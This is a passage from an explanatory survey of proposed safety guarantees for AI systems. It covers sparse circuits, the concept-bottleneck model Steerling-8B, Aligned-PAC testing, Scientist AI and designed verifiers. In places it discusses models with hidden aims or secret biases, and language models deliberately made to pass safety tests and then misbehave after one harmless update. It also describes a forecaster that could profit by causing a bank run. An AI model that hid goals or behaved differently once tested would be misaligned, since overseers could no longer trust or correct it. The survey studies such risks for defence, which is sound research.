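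A bridge could let developers study one important kind of behaviour in a large model, such as deception, without making a sparse copy of the whole model. Gao and colleagues suggest that this could support a safety case. However, the readable model would again only approximate the one in use, so Rudin's objection would still apply, since the two could differ in exactly the case that matters. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that very capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

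### A circuit for a task the model never learned

In February 2026 a researcher repeated the work with small models trained on simple English stories. The main result held up fairly well. On two of three tasks the sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, and on the third only some of them did. The circuits also looked readable, but the researcher found a problem with the pruning.

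The researcher then invented a nonsense task. Normally the model continues a phrase such as "when Rita smiled," with "she", and uses "he" after a man's name. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. No ordinary story would teach a model this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense answer more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task.

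Pruning can produce a behaviour that the full model doesn't have. Suppose that after a man's name four nodes add 3, −3, 2 and −2 to the score for "is". In the full model they cancel out, and the model doesn't write "is". If pruning removes the nodes that add −3 and −2, the score becomes 5 and the pruned model writes "is". This behaviour comes entirely from the choice of which nodes to remove, and such choices are easy to find among thousands of nodes.

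Pruning can also find the wrong circuit for a task the model does perform. The researcher used sentences of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so two rules fit equally well. One rule is to use the pronoun that matches the first name, and the other is to use the opposite of the pronoun that matches the second. The rules disagree when both names are male or both are female. The full model was right on 81 per cent of those sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. But of the 77 pruning runs that reached a low error, many produced circuits that gave the right answer almost no probability on those sentences. Runs that differed only in their random starting point could produce circuits that behaved quite differently.

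Some nodes changed their meaning. In the full model, one was positive for male names and close to zero for female names, but in the pruned circuit it was negative for female names. Someone who read only the circuit would have described the node wrongly.

In the replication, the researcher switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had used averages. The researcher chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, though with about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. The researcher said these results count against the pruning method but leave open whether sparse training is a good idea.

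The criticism weakens the figure of 16, because that figure compares circuits found by pruning. It weakens the bracket counter result less, since the whole model, with nothing removed, also failed on long lists. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their test was imperfect and that only a stricter one could give full confidence. One stricter test removes random subsets of the other nodes, or subsets chosen to make the circuit fail, instead of removing all of them at once. In the arithmetic above, the false circuit fails as soon as the nodes that add −3 and −2 are restored.

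*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a later paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, avoided pruning by studying single weights over all the training data. The researchers had a language model briefly describe when a given weight matters, then tested the description on new data. They could explain 17 to 35 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5 to 9 per cent in two ordinary ones. This is good evidence that sparse training makes weights easier to understand. But even in the better sparse model, about two-thirds of the nonzero weights had no description that passed the test, and anyone writing a compact proof about the model would have to assume worst-case behaviour for them.

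### Concept bottlenecks

Guide Labs made a different part of its model readable by using a concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts between the input and the answer. A model that identifies birds might first score a photograph for "red breast" and "short beak" and then choose the species from those scores alone. Developers need examples labelled with the concepts as well as the answers, but a person can then see which concepts led to an answer and correct any that were scored wrongly.

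These models tend to lose accuracy because no list of concepts captures everything useful in the input. Designers often add a side channel for the remaining information, which restores the accuracy but lets part of the answer bypass the concepts. Concepts can also leak, meaning that their scores carry information their labels don't cover. For example, a score labelled "sports" might also carry information about the writer's gender.

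Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model of this kind with 8 billion weights and described it as the first that can trace any word it writes to the prompt, human concepts and its training data. It is a diffusion language model, so it learns to fill in hidden words and writes text in blocks of up to 64 tokens, not strictly from left to right.

The company first needed a list of concepts. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a language model attached about 500 million tags to 44 million short passages. The researchers grouped these tags into more than 33,000 concepts and trained another model to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. Steerling-8B learned to recognise these known concepts, as well as about three times as many unknown concepts that it found without labels during training.

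### Adding up a prediction

After its last ordinary layer, Steerling-8B splits its activity into three parts: the known concepts, the unknown concepts and a remainder. Each part makes its own contribution to the score of every possible next word, and the contributions add up to the total. With invented numbers, the score for "goal" might look like this:

| Source | Activation | Effect per unit | Contribution |
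|---|---|---|---|
| "Football" (known) | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| "News report" (known) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| An unknown concept | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Remainder | – | – | 0.7 |
| Total | | | 6.0 |

This sum is exact, unlike most explanations made after training. Removing the "football" contribution while holding everything else fixed lowers the score by exactly 3.6.

The three parts add up exactly only because the model calculates the remainder by subtracting the two groups of concepts from its original activity. The sum would be just as exact if someone shuffled the names of the concepts, or if the concepts meant nothing and the remainder carried all the information. Guide Labs designed the training to prevent both, and this is what makes the split informative. The training penalises the model when its known concepts don't match the labels. It also randomly blanks out the remainder, 10 per cent of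 the time at first and 30 per cent later, so that the model can't depend on it too much. Another penalty applies when the unknown concepts repeat what the known ones already carry.

Madsen and colleagues measured how well this worked after each stage of training:

| Stage | Share of scores from concepts | Share from the remainder | Overlap between known and unknown concepts (lower is better) | Match between concepts and their names (out of 5) |
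|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | 85.1% | 14.9% | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Extra training, with more mathematics and code | 87.6% | 12.4% | 1.55 | 3.77 |
| Training to follow instructions | 89.3% | 10.7% | 2.86 | 3.81 |

About a ninth of the finished model's scores therefore comes from the remainder. The company trained a smaller version without the remainder, so that everything went through the concepts, but this made the model so much less capable that the company kept the remainder.

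The 89.3 per cent figure also slightly overstates the concepts' role. It counts known and unknown concepts together, so it doesn't show how much passes through the known concepts, which had names from the start. It is also based on the size of each contribution, regardless of whether it is positive or negative. If the known concepts add 5 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 4 and the remainder adds 1, the concepts' share is 90 per cent, even though the final score is only 2 and the remainder supplies half of it.

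A small remainder can decide the answer when two scores are close. Suppose a model that screens loan applications scores "approve" at 6.0 and "refuse" at 5.8, and the remainder contributes 0.7 to the first score and 0.2 to the second. Without the remainder, the scores would be 5.3 and 5.6, and the model would refuse. A person reading the concepts would find more support for refusal, even though the model approved the loan.

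### Does it get better with size?

Madsen and colleagues trained many small models, with and without the concept layer, using amounts of computing power that varied a thousandfold. Adding concepts slightly changed how quickly the models improved, and this effect did not grow with model size. The concept layer's share of the weights falls as models get larger, from about 89 per cent in a model with 10 million weights to 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. All four of the company's measures of interpretability improved with more computing power.

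The researchers used the small models to predict how Steerling-8B would turn out. They came close on its error at predicting text (2.61 predicted, 2.72 measured) and on most of the interpretability measures. The forecasts for larger models are much less certain. If the forecast is fitted to computing power alone, the share that comes from concepts approaches 100 per cent. If it is fitted to model size and amount of data separately, which matches the small models better, the share levels off at about 86 per cent, slightly below what Steerling-8B has already reached. So these results can't show whether the part that doesn't come from concepts would ever disappear.

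Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which their developers trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are average scores, in per cent, on seven tests before instruction training and six after it:

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
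| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B is about 11 per cent below the average of the others, close to the company's own estimate of 10. Afterwards it is about 26 per cent below. The table doesn't show how much of the gap is due to readability, because the models also differ in their data and computing power. Madsen and colleagues blame some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses on too little mathematics and code in the training data, and on hiding too many words late in training. The comparison between small models with and without concepts is a fairer test of how much readability reduces performance, and the reduction there was small. All the models in the table are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and nobody has shown that the result holds at that level.

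### The layers underneath

The concept layer is at the very end of the network, after an ordinary transformer that contains the other 96 per cent of the weights and computes how active each concept should be. Knowing that "football" added 3.6 to the score for "goal" therefore doesn't explain why the football concept was active. The reason hardly matters in that case, but it would matter if the loan model's answer depended on a concept named "financial risk". The applicant would want to know whether their debts or their surname activated that concept, and finding out would require examining the layers underneath.

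Guide Labs offers some help with this. Because the model learned to fill in hidden words, it can treat a hidden word as missing information, so people can estimate how a score would change if a given word in the prompt were hidden. This can reveal that the surname mattered, but it doesn't describe the steps in between, and it is only an estimate, whereas the concept sum is exact. The third kind of tracing finds training passages that resemble the output, though Madsen and colleagues caution that these passages did not necessarily cause it.

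They are equally clear about the layers underneath, and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. They call a model inherently interpretable if it can answer particular questions faithfully. By that definition the exact sum is an achievement. But the sum leaves out most of what a safety audit would look for, since a hidden aim would probably operate in the layers that choose the concepts.

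The concept names are also a poor guide to the model's aims, because most of them describe what a passage is about. A concept named "fraud" would mark text about fraud, and it could be as active in a warning to customers as in an attempt to cheat them.

### Testing the concepts

One way to test whether a concept matters is to strengthen it inside the model and see what the model writes. Guide Labs tried this after the main training, using a language model to score from 0 to 2 how strongly the concept appeared in the text. Strengthening a concept gave an average score of 1.07, compared with 0.91 for asking for it in the prompt. But the writing got worse, and roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them.

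They concluded that training had never exposed the model to such a push, and added short training phases that taught it to respond. Afterwards the average rose to 1.25 and the writing improved. The added training makes the model easier to control but the test less informative, because a concept that responds after training rewarded the response is weaker evidence about how the model uses the concept when nobody is pushing it.

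A forum post about *Steerling-8B* makes a broader objection of this kind but doesn't test it. It argues that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable while the concepts had no real effect on its decisions. That claim is too strong for the final step, where the concepts' contributions are part of the sum. But the worry is reasonable for the layers underneath, which could learn to produce the expected labels while the information that determines the output passes through the unknown concepts or the remainder.

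All the measurements of Steerling-8B described here come from Guide Labs, the company that built it, and some of them used a language model as judge. Guide Labs has released the model, so outsiders could run better tests, such as training it to have a secret bias, as in AuditBench, and seeing whether people who read only its concepts notice. This would also show whether the bias appears under a known concept, where auditors would look for it, or somewhere unlabeled.

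### What a readable part adds to a proof

A readable circuit can make a proof much shorter. In the circuit that closes strings, suppose, again with invented numbers, that the signal for the type of quotation mark is 1 at an opening double mark, −1 at an opening single mark, and somewhere between −1 and 1 everywhere else. Suppose also that the attention head always gives at least 90 per cent of its weight to the opening mark. For a double mark the copied signal is then at least 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and for a single mark it is at most −0.8. The circuit therefore closes every string correctly, whatever its length or contents. A computer only has to check the two assumptions instead of trying every string.

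The rest of the network can still change the answer. If 100 other nodes can each push the signal by up to 0.05, their worst combined effect is 5, which exceeds the margin of 0.8, so the proof fails. If only 10 nodes are connected to that signal, the worst case is 0.5, and the proof works for the whole network. Sparse training reduces the number of connections a proof has to consider, which is the best reason to think it could help with guarantees. This would help even if nobody knew what those 10 nodes were for.

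Steerling-8B's concept sum is less useful for guarantees. Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that the model never gives instructions for making a weapon, and removes everything the concept "weapons" adds to the scores. Other known concepts such as "chemistry", the unknown concepts and the remainder can still raise the scores of the same words. To rule this out, the developer would need limits on what the layers underneath can produce for any prompt, which is the problem verifiers face in any large transformer.

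Neither kind of readability shows what the model should do. Python's grammar determines which quotation mark is right, so anyone who reads the string circuit can judge whether it is correct. Suppose researchers found an equally clear circuit that makes a chatbot agree more readily with users who sound upset. Even if they knew exactly what it computes and could predict when it would act, they would still have to decide whether it was tact or flattery, and state that judgment precisely, before anyone could prove that the model behaves as intended.

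## Aligned-PAC and Scientist AI: guarantees drawn from the training procedure

To prove something about a network from its circuits, researchers have to understand the circuits and bound the effect of the rest of the network. Some try to avoid that work by studying how developers trained a system or how testers sampled its behaviour. They try to prove that such a procedure rarely produces or passes a bad system. Nobody has to read the weights, so the size of the network matters much less. The result is a probability over training runs or test samples, and it reveals little about what a particular network computes.

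Ordinary learning theory, known as PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, proves that a model's average error on new examples will very probably be close to its error on the training examples, if there are enough training examples for the range of models that training could choose from. This guarantee holds only for new examples from the same source and for the measure of error the developer chose, so it doesn't establish that the measure captures what people want.

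### Many requirements in place of one

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose a framework called Aligned-PAC to deal with that second limit. A developer writes many requirements, each covering one aspect of the intended behaviour. Each requirement has a source of examples, a loss that scores behaviour from 0 (good) to 1 (bad), and a maximum average loss.

Their main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Human drivers are a flawed model, since many roll slowly past stop signs, and a single average hides rare dangers. With invented numbers, suppose that one moment in 10,000 involves a hazard:

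| | Loss in ordinary driving | Loss in hazards | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.099 | 0.9 | 0.0991 |
| Model B | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0.1000 |

Model A has the better average loss, although it handles hazards very badly. If the loss in hazards must separately stay below 0.2, model A fails, however well it does on ordinary roads.

The developer trains the model on some requirements and holds others back. If the model also meets the ones held back, it has probably learned something broader than the training requirements.

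### The validation theorem

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure how far a trained model's loss on each requirement exceeds that requirement's limit, and square the result. A model with a loss of 0.3 on a requirement with a limit of 0.1 has a squared violation of 0.2² = 0.04, and a model that meets the limit scores 0. The "mis-alignment gap" is the average squared violation over the whole population of requirements minus the average over the training requirements.

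To estimate it, testers draw *N* fresh requirements from the population and *N* from the training set, and try the model on *k* new examples of each. Their estimate will be within ε of the true gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, if they use

*N* = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and *k* = 1/ε, both rounded up.

For an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(80) is about 4.382. *N* is then 3,506 and *k* is 10, so the test needs 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples. For an error of 0.01, the testers need about 350,000 fresh requirements, which somebody has to write, and 70 million examples, which a computer can run.

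The theorem holds for a network of any size, trained in any way. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a second method, for which the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and prove that no method can beat that rate in general. But with the constants in their proof, the second method needs fewer examples than the simple one only when the error is around 0.001 or smaller.

With an error of 0.1, the test might not distinguish a model with no violations from one that exceeds every limit by 0.3, because the second model's average squared violation is only 0.09. A small gap also doesn't imply small violations, since a model that violates old and new requirements equally badly has a gap of zero.

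Another of their tests gives a certificate that is easier to interpret. Testers accept the model only if its measured loss is within the limit on every requirement they draw. With 600 requirements and 35 examples of each, 21,000 in total, a model whose loss is more than 0.1 over the limit on more than 1 per cent of requirements will pass at most 5 per cent of the time. If testers could measure each loss exactly, 300 requirements would be enough, by the same 3/*t* rule that applies to failure-free hours of flight software. The test may reject a good model, because if a model only just meets its limits, its measured loss will often exceed some of them by chance.

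### What the certificate covers

Both results apply to a population of requirements as a whole, but the most important requirement may be a rare one. Suppose one requirement in 10,000 is never to help anyone make a biological weapon. A random sample of 3,506 requirements has about a 30 per cent chance of including it, and a sample of 600 has about a 6 per cent chance. Even if the sample includes it, ten examples would probably not expose a model that gives such help once in a thousand attempts. A developer can test that requirement much more heavily, but the confidence then comes from the extra testing rather than from either result.

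The population of requirements is itself an assumption. The courier firm could write thousands of requirements for short trips, long trips, night trips and heavy parcels, but if every trip covers one kilometre a minute, as in its old records, the model that charges partly by time passes them all. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write requirements and search for missing ones, but they warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test. They list the choice of population as an open problem.

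The theorem also assumes that the developer settled on the model before the test. Suppose a company tests 20 bad models, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 per cent. A developer who uses the results to choose or adjust a model needs fresh requirements for the next test.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a method that trains a model, gives more weight to the requirements that the model met worst, trains another, and finally picks one of the models at random for each use. The average loss of this mixture meets every training requirement if some model meets them all with room to spare and each round of training gets close enough to the best possible result. For 100 requirements and a slack of 0.1, about 24,000 rounds are sufficient by their theorem, which is far too many for a large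 language model. The guarantee also covers only the training requirements. It is not yet known how many of them a developer needs before success carries over to new ones, so for now the framework offers a way to check alignment but no theorem that training will produce it.

### What one more update can do

Developers often update a model after testing it, and customers adapt models to their own data. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that testers who see only a model's answers can't certify how it will behave after a further update, even with unlimited questions.

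Two versions of the courier's model show why. Each multiplies the distance by two weights in turn, so its price per kilometre is the product of the weights. One has weights of 1 and 3, and the other has 0.1 and 30. Both charge exactly 3 euros per kilometre, and nobody could tell them apart by asking for prices. The firm now updates both models once, with a step size of 0.05, on a new delivery of 1 kilometre that cost 4 euros. The slope for each weight depends on the size of the other weight, so the two models change by very different amounts:

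| | Weights before | Price per km before | Weights after | Price per km after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 and 3 | 3 | 1.3 and 3.1 | 4.03 |
| Second model | 0.1 and 30 | 3 | 3.1 and 30.01 | 93.03 |

The theorem covers any set of forbidden answers and any update data, under mild conditions. A network can avoid every forbidden answer before the update and give some of them after a single step on harmless data. Networks with more spare units can hide more forbidden answers in this way.

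Bakman and colleagues also produced language models that passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to harmful requests, then misbehaved after one harmless update. They made these models fragile on purpose, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary training produces such models. The proof likewise shows that fragile networks exist, but not how common they are.

Testing again after each update avoids the problem when updates are rare, and Aligned-PAC requires a fixed model anyway. Retesting doesn't help with a system that changes its weights during use. Reading the weights can help, since anyone who saw 0.1 and 30 could calculate what the next update would do. Other theorems limit what questions alone can establish, even about a model that never changes.

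### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and founder of the nonprofit research institute LawZero, wants to change what training aims for. He told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. He proposes Scientist AI, a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no aims of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

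According to the Scientist AI proposal, hidden goals arise from two features of current training. Models learn to imitate human text, which expresses human drives such as self-preservation, and then learn to produce answers that people approve of. Scientist AI would instead aim for the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities reached by updating a starting belief on the evidence using the rules of probability.

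To keep a model from imitating its training data, for example by repeating a brochure's praise for a drug, a program would first rewrite the data so that "the brochure claimed the drug works" is a fact about the brochure, not about the drug. Suppose the predictor starts with a 20 per cent belief that the drug works, and the maker's brochure would praise the drug 99 per cent of the time if it worked and 90 per cent of the time if it didn't. Reading the brochure should then raise the belief only to 0.198/(0.198 + 0.72), or 22 per cent. Success in a trial that working drugs pass 80 per cent of the time and useless ones pass 10 per cent of the time should raise it from 20 to 67 per cent.

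The other rule is that training must never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose that if the system announces a 50 per cent chance of a run on a fragile bank, the chance is 50 per cent, but if it announces 95 per cent, customers panic and the chance becomes 95 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, but a system rewarded for being proved right would do better by announcing 95 per cent and causing the run. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of data, so it could not receive such a reward. Separate, auditable code would choose between the two forecasts by a written rule, such as preferring the safer one.

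That code would also act as a guardrail. It would use the predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the chance of a harm the designers had specified, compared with giving no answer, and withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

### The limit of training, and before it

If training reached the lowest possible loss, the predictor would match the Bayesian posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues prove that this posterior has no built-in preference between futures that the starting belief treats as equivalent. The guarded system would then be safe, on the further assumption that the guardrail is adequate when it uses these ideal probabilities. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, so small risks could add up. Suppose each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of a disaster (the natural logarithm of its odds) by 0.01, for a total of 10. The odds would then be about 22,000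 times higher, so a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2 per cent.

Real training stops before the limit. For that case, Bengio and colleagues group predictors into bands with similar loss and call a predictor dangerous if it raises the chance of the harm above a set threshold despite the guardrail. They prove that at any step of training

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are still random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

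The proof is short, and the safety argument depends on reasons to think both numbers are small. Serious harm would require many wrong safety judgements that fit together, and nothing in training would favour such a pattern. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that seriously harms 100 users, with the guardrail misjudging 100 messages to each. If 1 per cent of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

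They point out that the tiny number was calculated by assuming independence, which the theorem doesn't require, so Butler and Finelli's objection applies to the number. If one blind spot could cause all 10,000 errors, and one predictor in 100 had it, the share would be one in 100.

Nobody can directly calculate *C* or *R*. Sampling random networks wouldn't determine *R*, because only the accurate bands matter and random networks almost never predict well. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Such a search could show that *R* is too large but, as they acknowledge, couldn't certify that it is small.

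### Objections to Scientist AI

One objection is that real data and computing power are finite. Bengio and colleagues reply that these limits make a predictor inaccurate but don't give it a reason to steer events, and that the system can abstain when unsure. This is a fair answer to the worry about hidden goals, but it doesn't make the predictor's estimates of harm correct. Their claims about accuracy hold only as data and computing power grow without limit. The safety claim also measures risk by the posterior, so even an honest predictor will miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.

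Other parts of the design are unfinished. Bengio and colleagues specify what the program that rewrites the training data must achieve but don't supply an algorithm. They also leave designers to specify the harm, and they concede that the network could hold beliefs it never puts into words. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case based on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case does not cover human misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor.

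The philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai assessed an earlier version of the idea in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). They expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than conventionally trained models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies strong reasons to use something else. They add that agency might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and that a system without agency could still do harm, for example by manipulating people through conversation. But they rate Scientist AI among the more promising of the seven methods they compared, because it avoids most of the weaknesses that the others share.

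Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the same mathematics could be used to build an agent with similar guarantees, which would answer the complaint that customers want systems that act. The host, Wiblin, reports that critics also fear Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends using the predictor alongside independent verification and operational controls, which seems the most that the predictor's present guarantees can support.

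### Which solution does training find?

Bengio's *C* depends on which networks training favours among the many that fit the data equally well. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory is an attempt to answer that question with geometry. Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) introduces the theory to mathematicians.

Take two models with two weights each, *a* and *b*, both between −1 and 1. The loss of the first is *a*² + *b*², which is zero only when both weights are zero. The loss of the second is *a*²*b*², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The second model has far more settings that are nearly perfect:

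| Loss no higher than | Area of settings, first model | Area of settings, second model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.22 | 700 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.00000003 | 0.004 | 130,000 |

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast this area shrinks as the permitted loss ε falls. The area is roughly proportional to ε<sup>λ</sup>, where λ is 1 for the first model and ½ for the second (which also has a logarithmic factor). Many statistical methods assume that the best setting is a single point, as in the first model. Large neural networks are more like the second, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function.

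Watanabe's theorem concerns a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights according to how well they explain the data. With *n* examples, its expected error on new data is about λ/*n*. Its belief also moves towards the solutions with the smallest λ, which is a precise version of the idea that learning favours simple solutions. If two mechanisms fit the data perfectly and have λ values of 1 and 2, the learner favours the first by a factor of very roughly 1,000 after 1,000 examples and a million after a million.

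This preference can leave the choice of rule undecided. In the courier's original two-weight model, every pair of weights that adds up to 3 fits the old records, and λ is ½ at each of them. The theory therefore does not favor the intended rule, 3 and 0, over 1.5 and 1.5. The starting point of gradient descent decided the result there.

Levine says the theorem is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't apply directly to gradient descent, which follows one path from one starting point instead of weighing every possibility. But mathematicians have derived gradient descent as an approximation of a Bayesian rule, and researchers can still estimate λ near the solution that training reached. This estimate sometimes jumps as a network learns, which seems to mark the formation of a new internal structure, though most of the evidence for this comes from fairly small networks.

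One of Levine's open problems shows how much is missing. Networks often learn in stages, with long plateaus followed by sudden drops in loss. In the simplest mathematical model of this, each plateau happens near a point where the loss can still fall in some direction. The usual definition of a local λ works only at local minima, so mathematicians first have to decide what to measure during the plateaus.

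Even if the theory fully covered gradient descent, it would not show that the mechanism training favours is the intended one. Levine gives the example of an agent trained to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, and it ignored the coin when researchers moved it. In a simplified one-dimensional version of the game, mathematicians can prove which rule a linear model will learn, and the answer depends on how the designer represents the input. The probability that a two-layer network learns to move right is an open problem, even when the network is only two units wide.

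## Guaranteed Safe AI: checking a trained system's outputs with a designed verifier

The guardrail in Scientist AI relies on a trained predictor's estimate of harm, so its reliability depends on how well that predictor was trained. Guaranteed Safe AI instead uses a separate verifier that people design. A trained system proposes an action, such as a schedule for a power grid, and the verifier allows it only if there is a proof that the result will be safe, so nobody has to understand the trained system.

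*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of methods its name. Bengio was one of the 17 people who wrote it, along with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had made a stronger claim the year before.

### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, an output meets the specification or has at most a certain probability of failing it.

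Without a world model, a verifier can check a system's outputs but not their consequences. Reluplex's proofs about ACAS Xu had this limit. Bak and Tran found collisions by adding a simple world model of two moving aircraft.

Dalrymple and colleagues think a world model may be much easier to understand than the AI system itself. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a network that plays chess well. They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

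| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No measured guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A trained generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against models people made | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests that allow comparison between systems |
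| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties | Tests that vary a template at random |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Formal logic in which trained networks recognise some concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
| 5 | None, because the rule holds in every possible world | Formal rules that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using internal activity too |
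| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

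The numbers in one column don't correspond to those in another. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. The audits of commercial chatbots mostly use verifiers at levels 1 to 5. The courier's proof that no delivery would cost more than 114 euros is at level 10.

### A tank that cannot overflow

Suppose a water tank must never hold more than 10 units. In each step, a pump drains some water and then at most 1 unit flows in. A trained controller, whose weights nobody understands, proposes how much to drain. The verifier allows the proposal only if

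level − drain + 1 ≤ 10.

Otherwise it ignores the controller, and a fallback drains 3 units.

The proof that the tank never overflows is by induction. The level starts at or below 10, so it is enough to show that no step can raise it above 10. Suppose the level is at or below 10 when a step begins. If the verifier allows the proposed drain, the inequality guarantees that the level ends at or below 10, since the inflow is at most 1. If the fallback runs, the level ends at or below 10 − 3 + 1 = 8. Either way, the next step also begins at or below 10, so the level never passes 10.

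The proof doesn't depend on the controller's weights, so it holds even if the controller is badly trained or tries to flood the building. In the first three steps below, the controller drains nothing and the tank stays within its limit. In the fourth, a storm adds 5 units at once.

| Step | Level | Proposed drain | Highest level the model allows | Drain used | Inflow | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
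| 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 11 (rejected) | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 13 |

The verifier made no mistake in step 4. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a tank that never receives more than 1 unit at a time.

The designers could instead assume an inflow of up to 5. The verifier would then allow a drain only if it left at most 5 units in the tank, and the fallback would have to drain at least 5, because draining 3 from a full tank would let it reach 12. Half the tank would be kept empty for storms, and an inflow of 6 could still make it overflow. The specification also covers only overflow, so the verifier would let the controller empty the tank at every step, even if a village depended on the water.

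Dalrymple and colleagues want the calculation to account for uncertainty about the world model. If the model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 100 steps guarantees at least a 90 per cent probability of safety. For 1,000 steps the figure falls to 37 per cent. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period at a time. They also recommend run-time assurance like that used on aircraft, with a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If the inflow rose gradually, a monitor could start the fallback when it measured 2 units, but it couldn't help if the inflow jumped from 1 to 5 in a single step.

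### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that building AI to satisfy mathematically proven requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They reason that even the most intelligent system can't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible, and that a simple program can check a proof no person could have found. They expect a hostile AI to find the weakness in any system that can't be proven safe.

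Their plan depends on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and a computer can check the proof before running the program. AI would discover useful methods and write them as proof-carrying code. Chips would not run anything else, and other hardware would enforce similar rules. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it with drones. The plan would stop the group at several points, because DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without a proof of safety.

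They expect that the programs people end up using will generally not be neural networks, which seem too messy to verify. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy case in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted the network's learned method into Python code. His team then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Applied to the courier's two-weight model, such a tool would produce the rule 1.5 × kilometres + 1.5 × minutes. Any attempt to prove that the price depends only on distance would then fail, revealing the firm's mistake.

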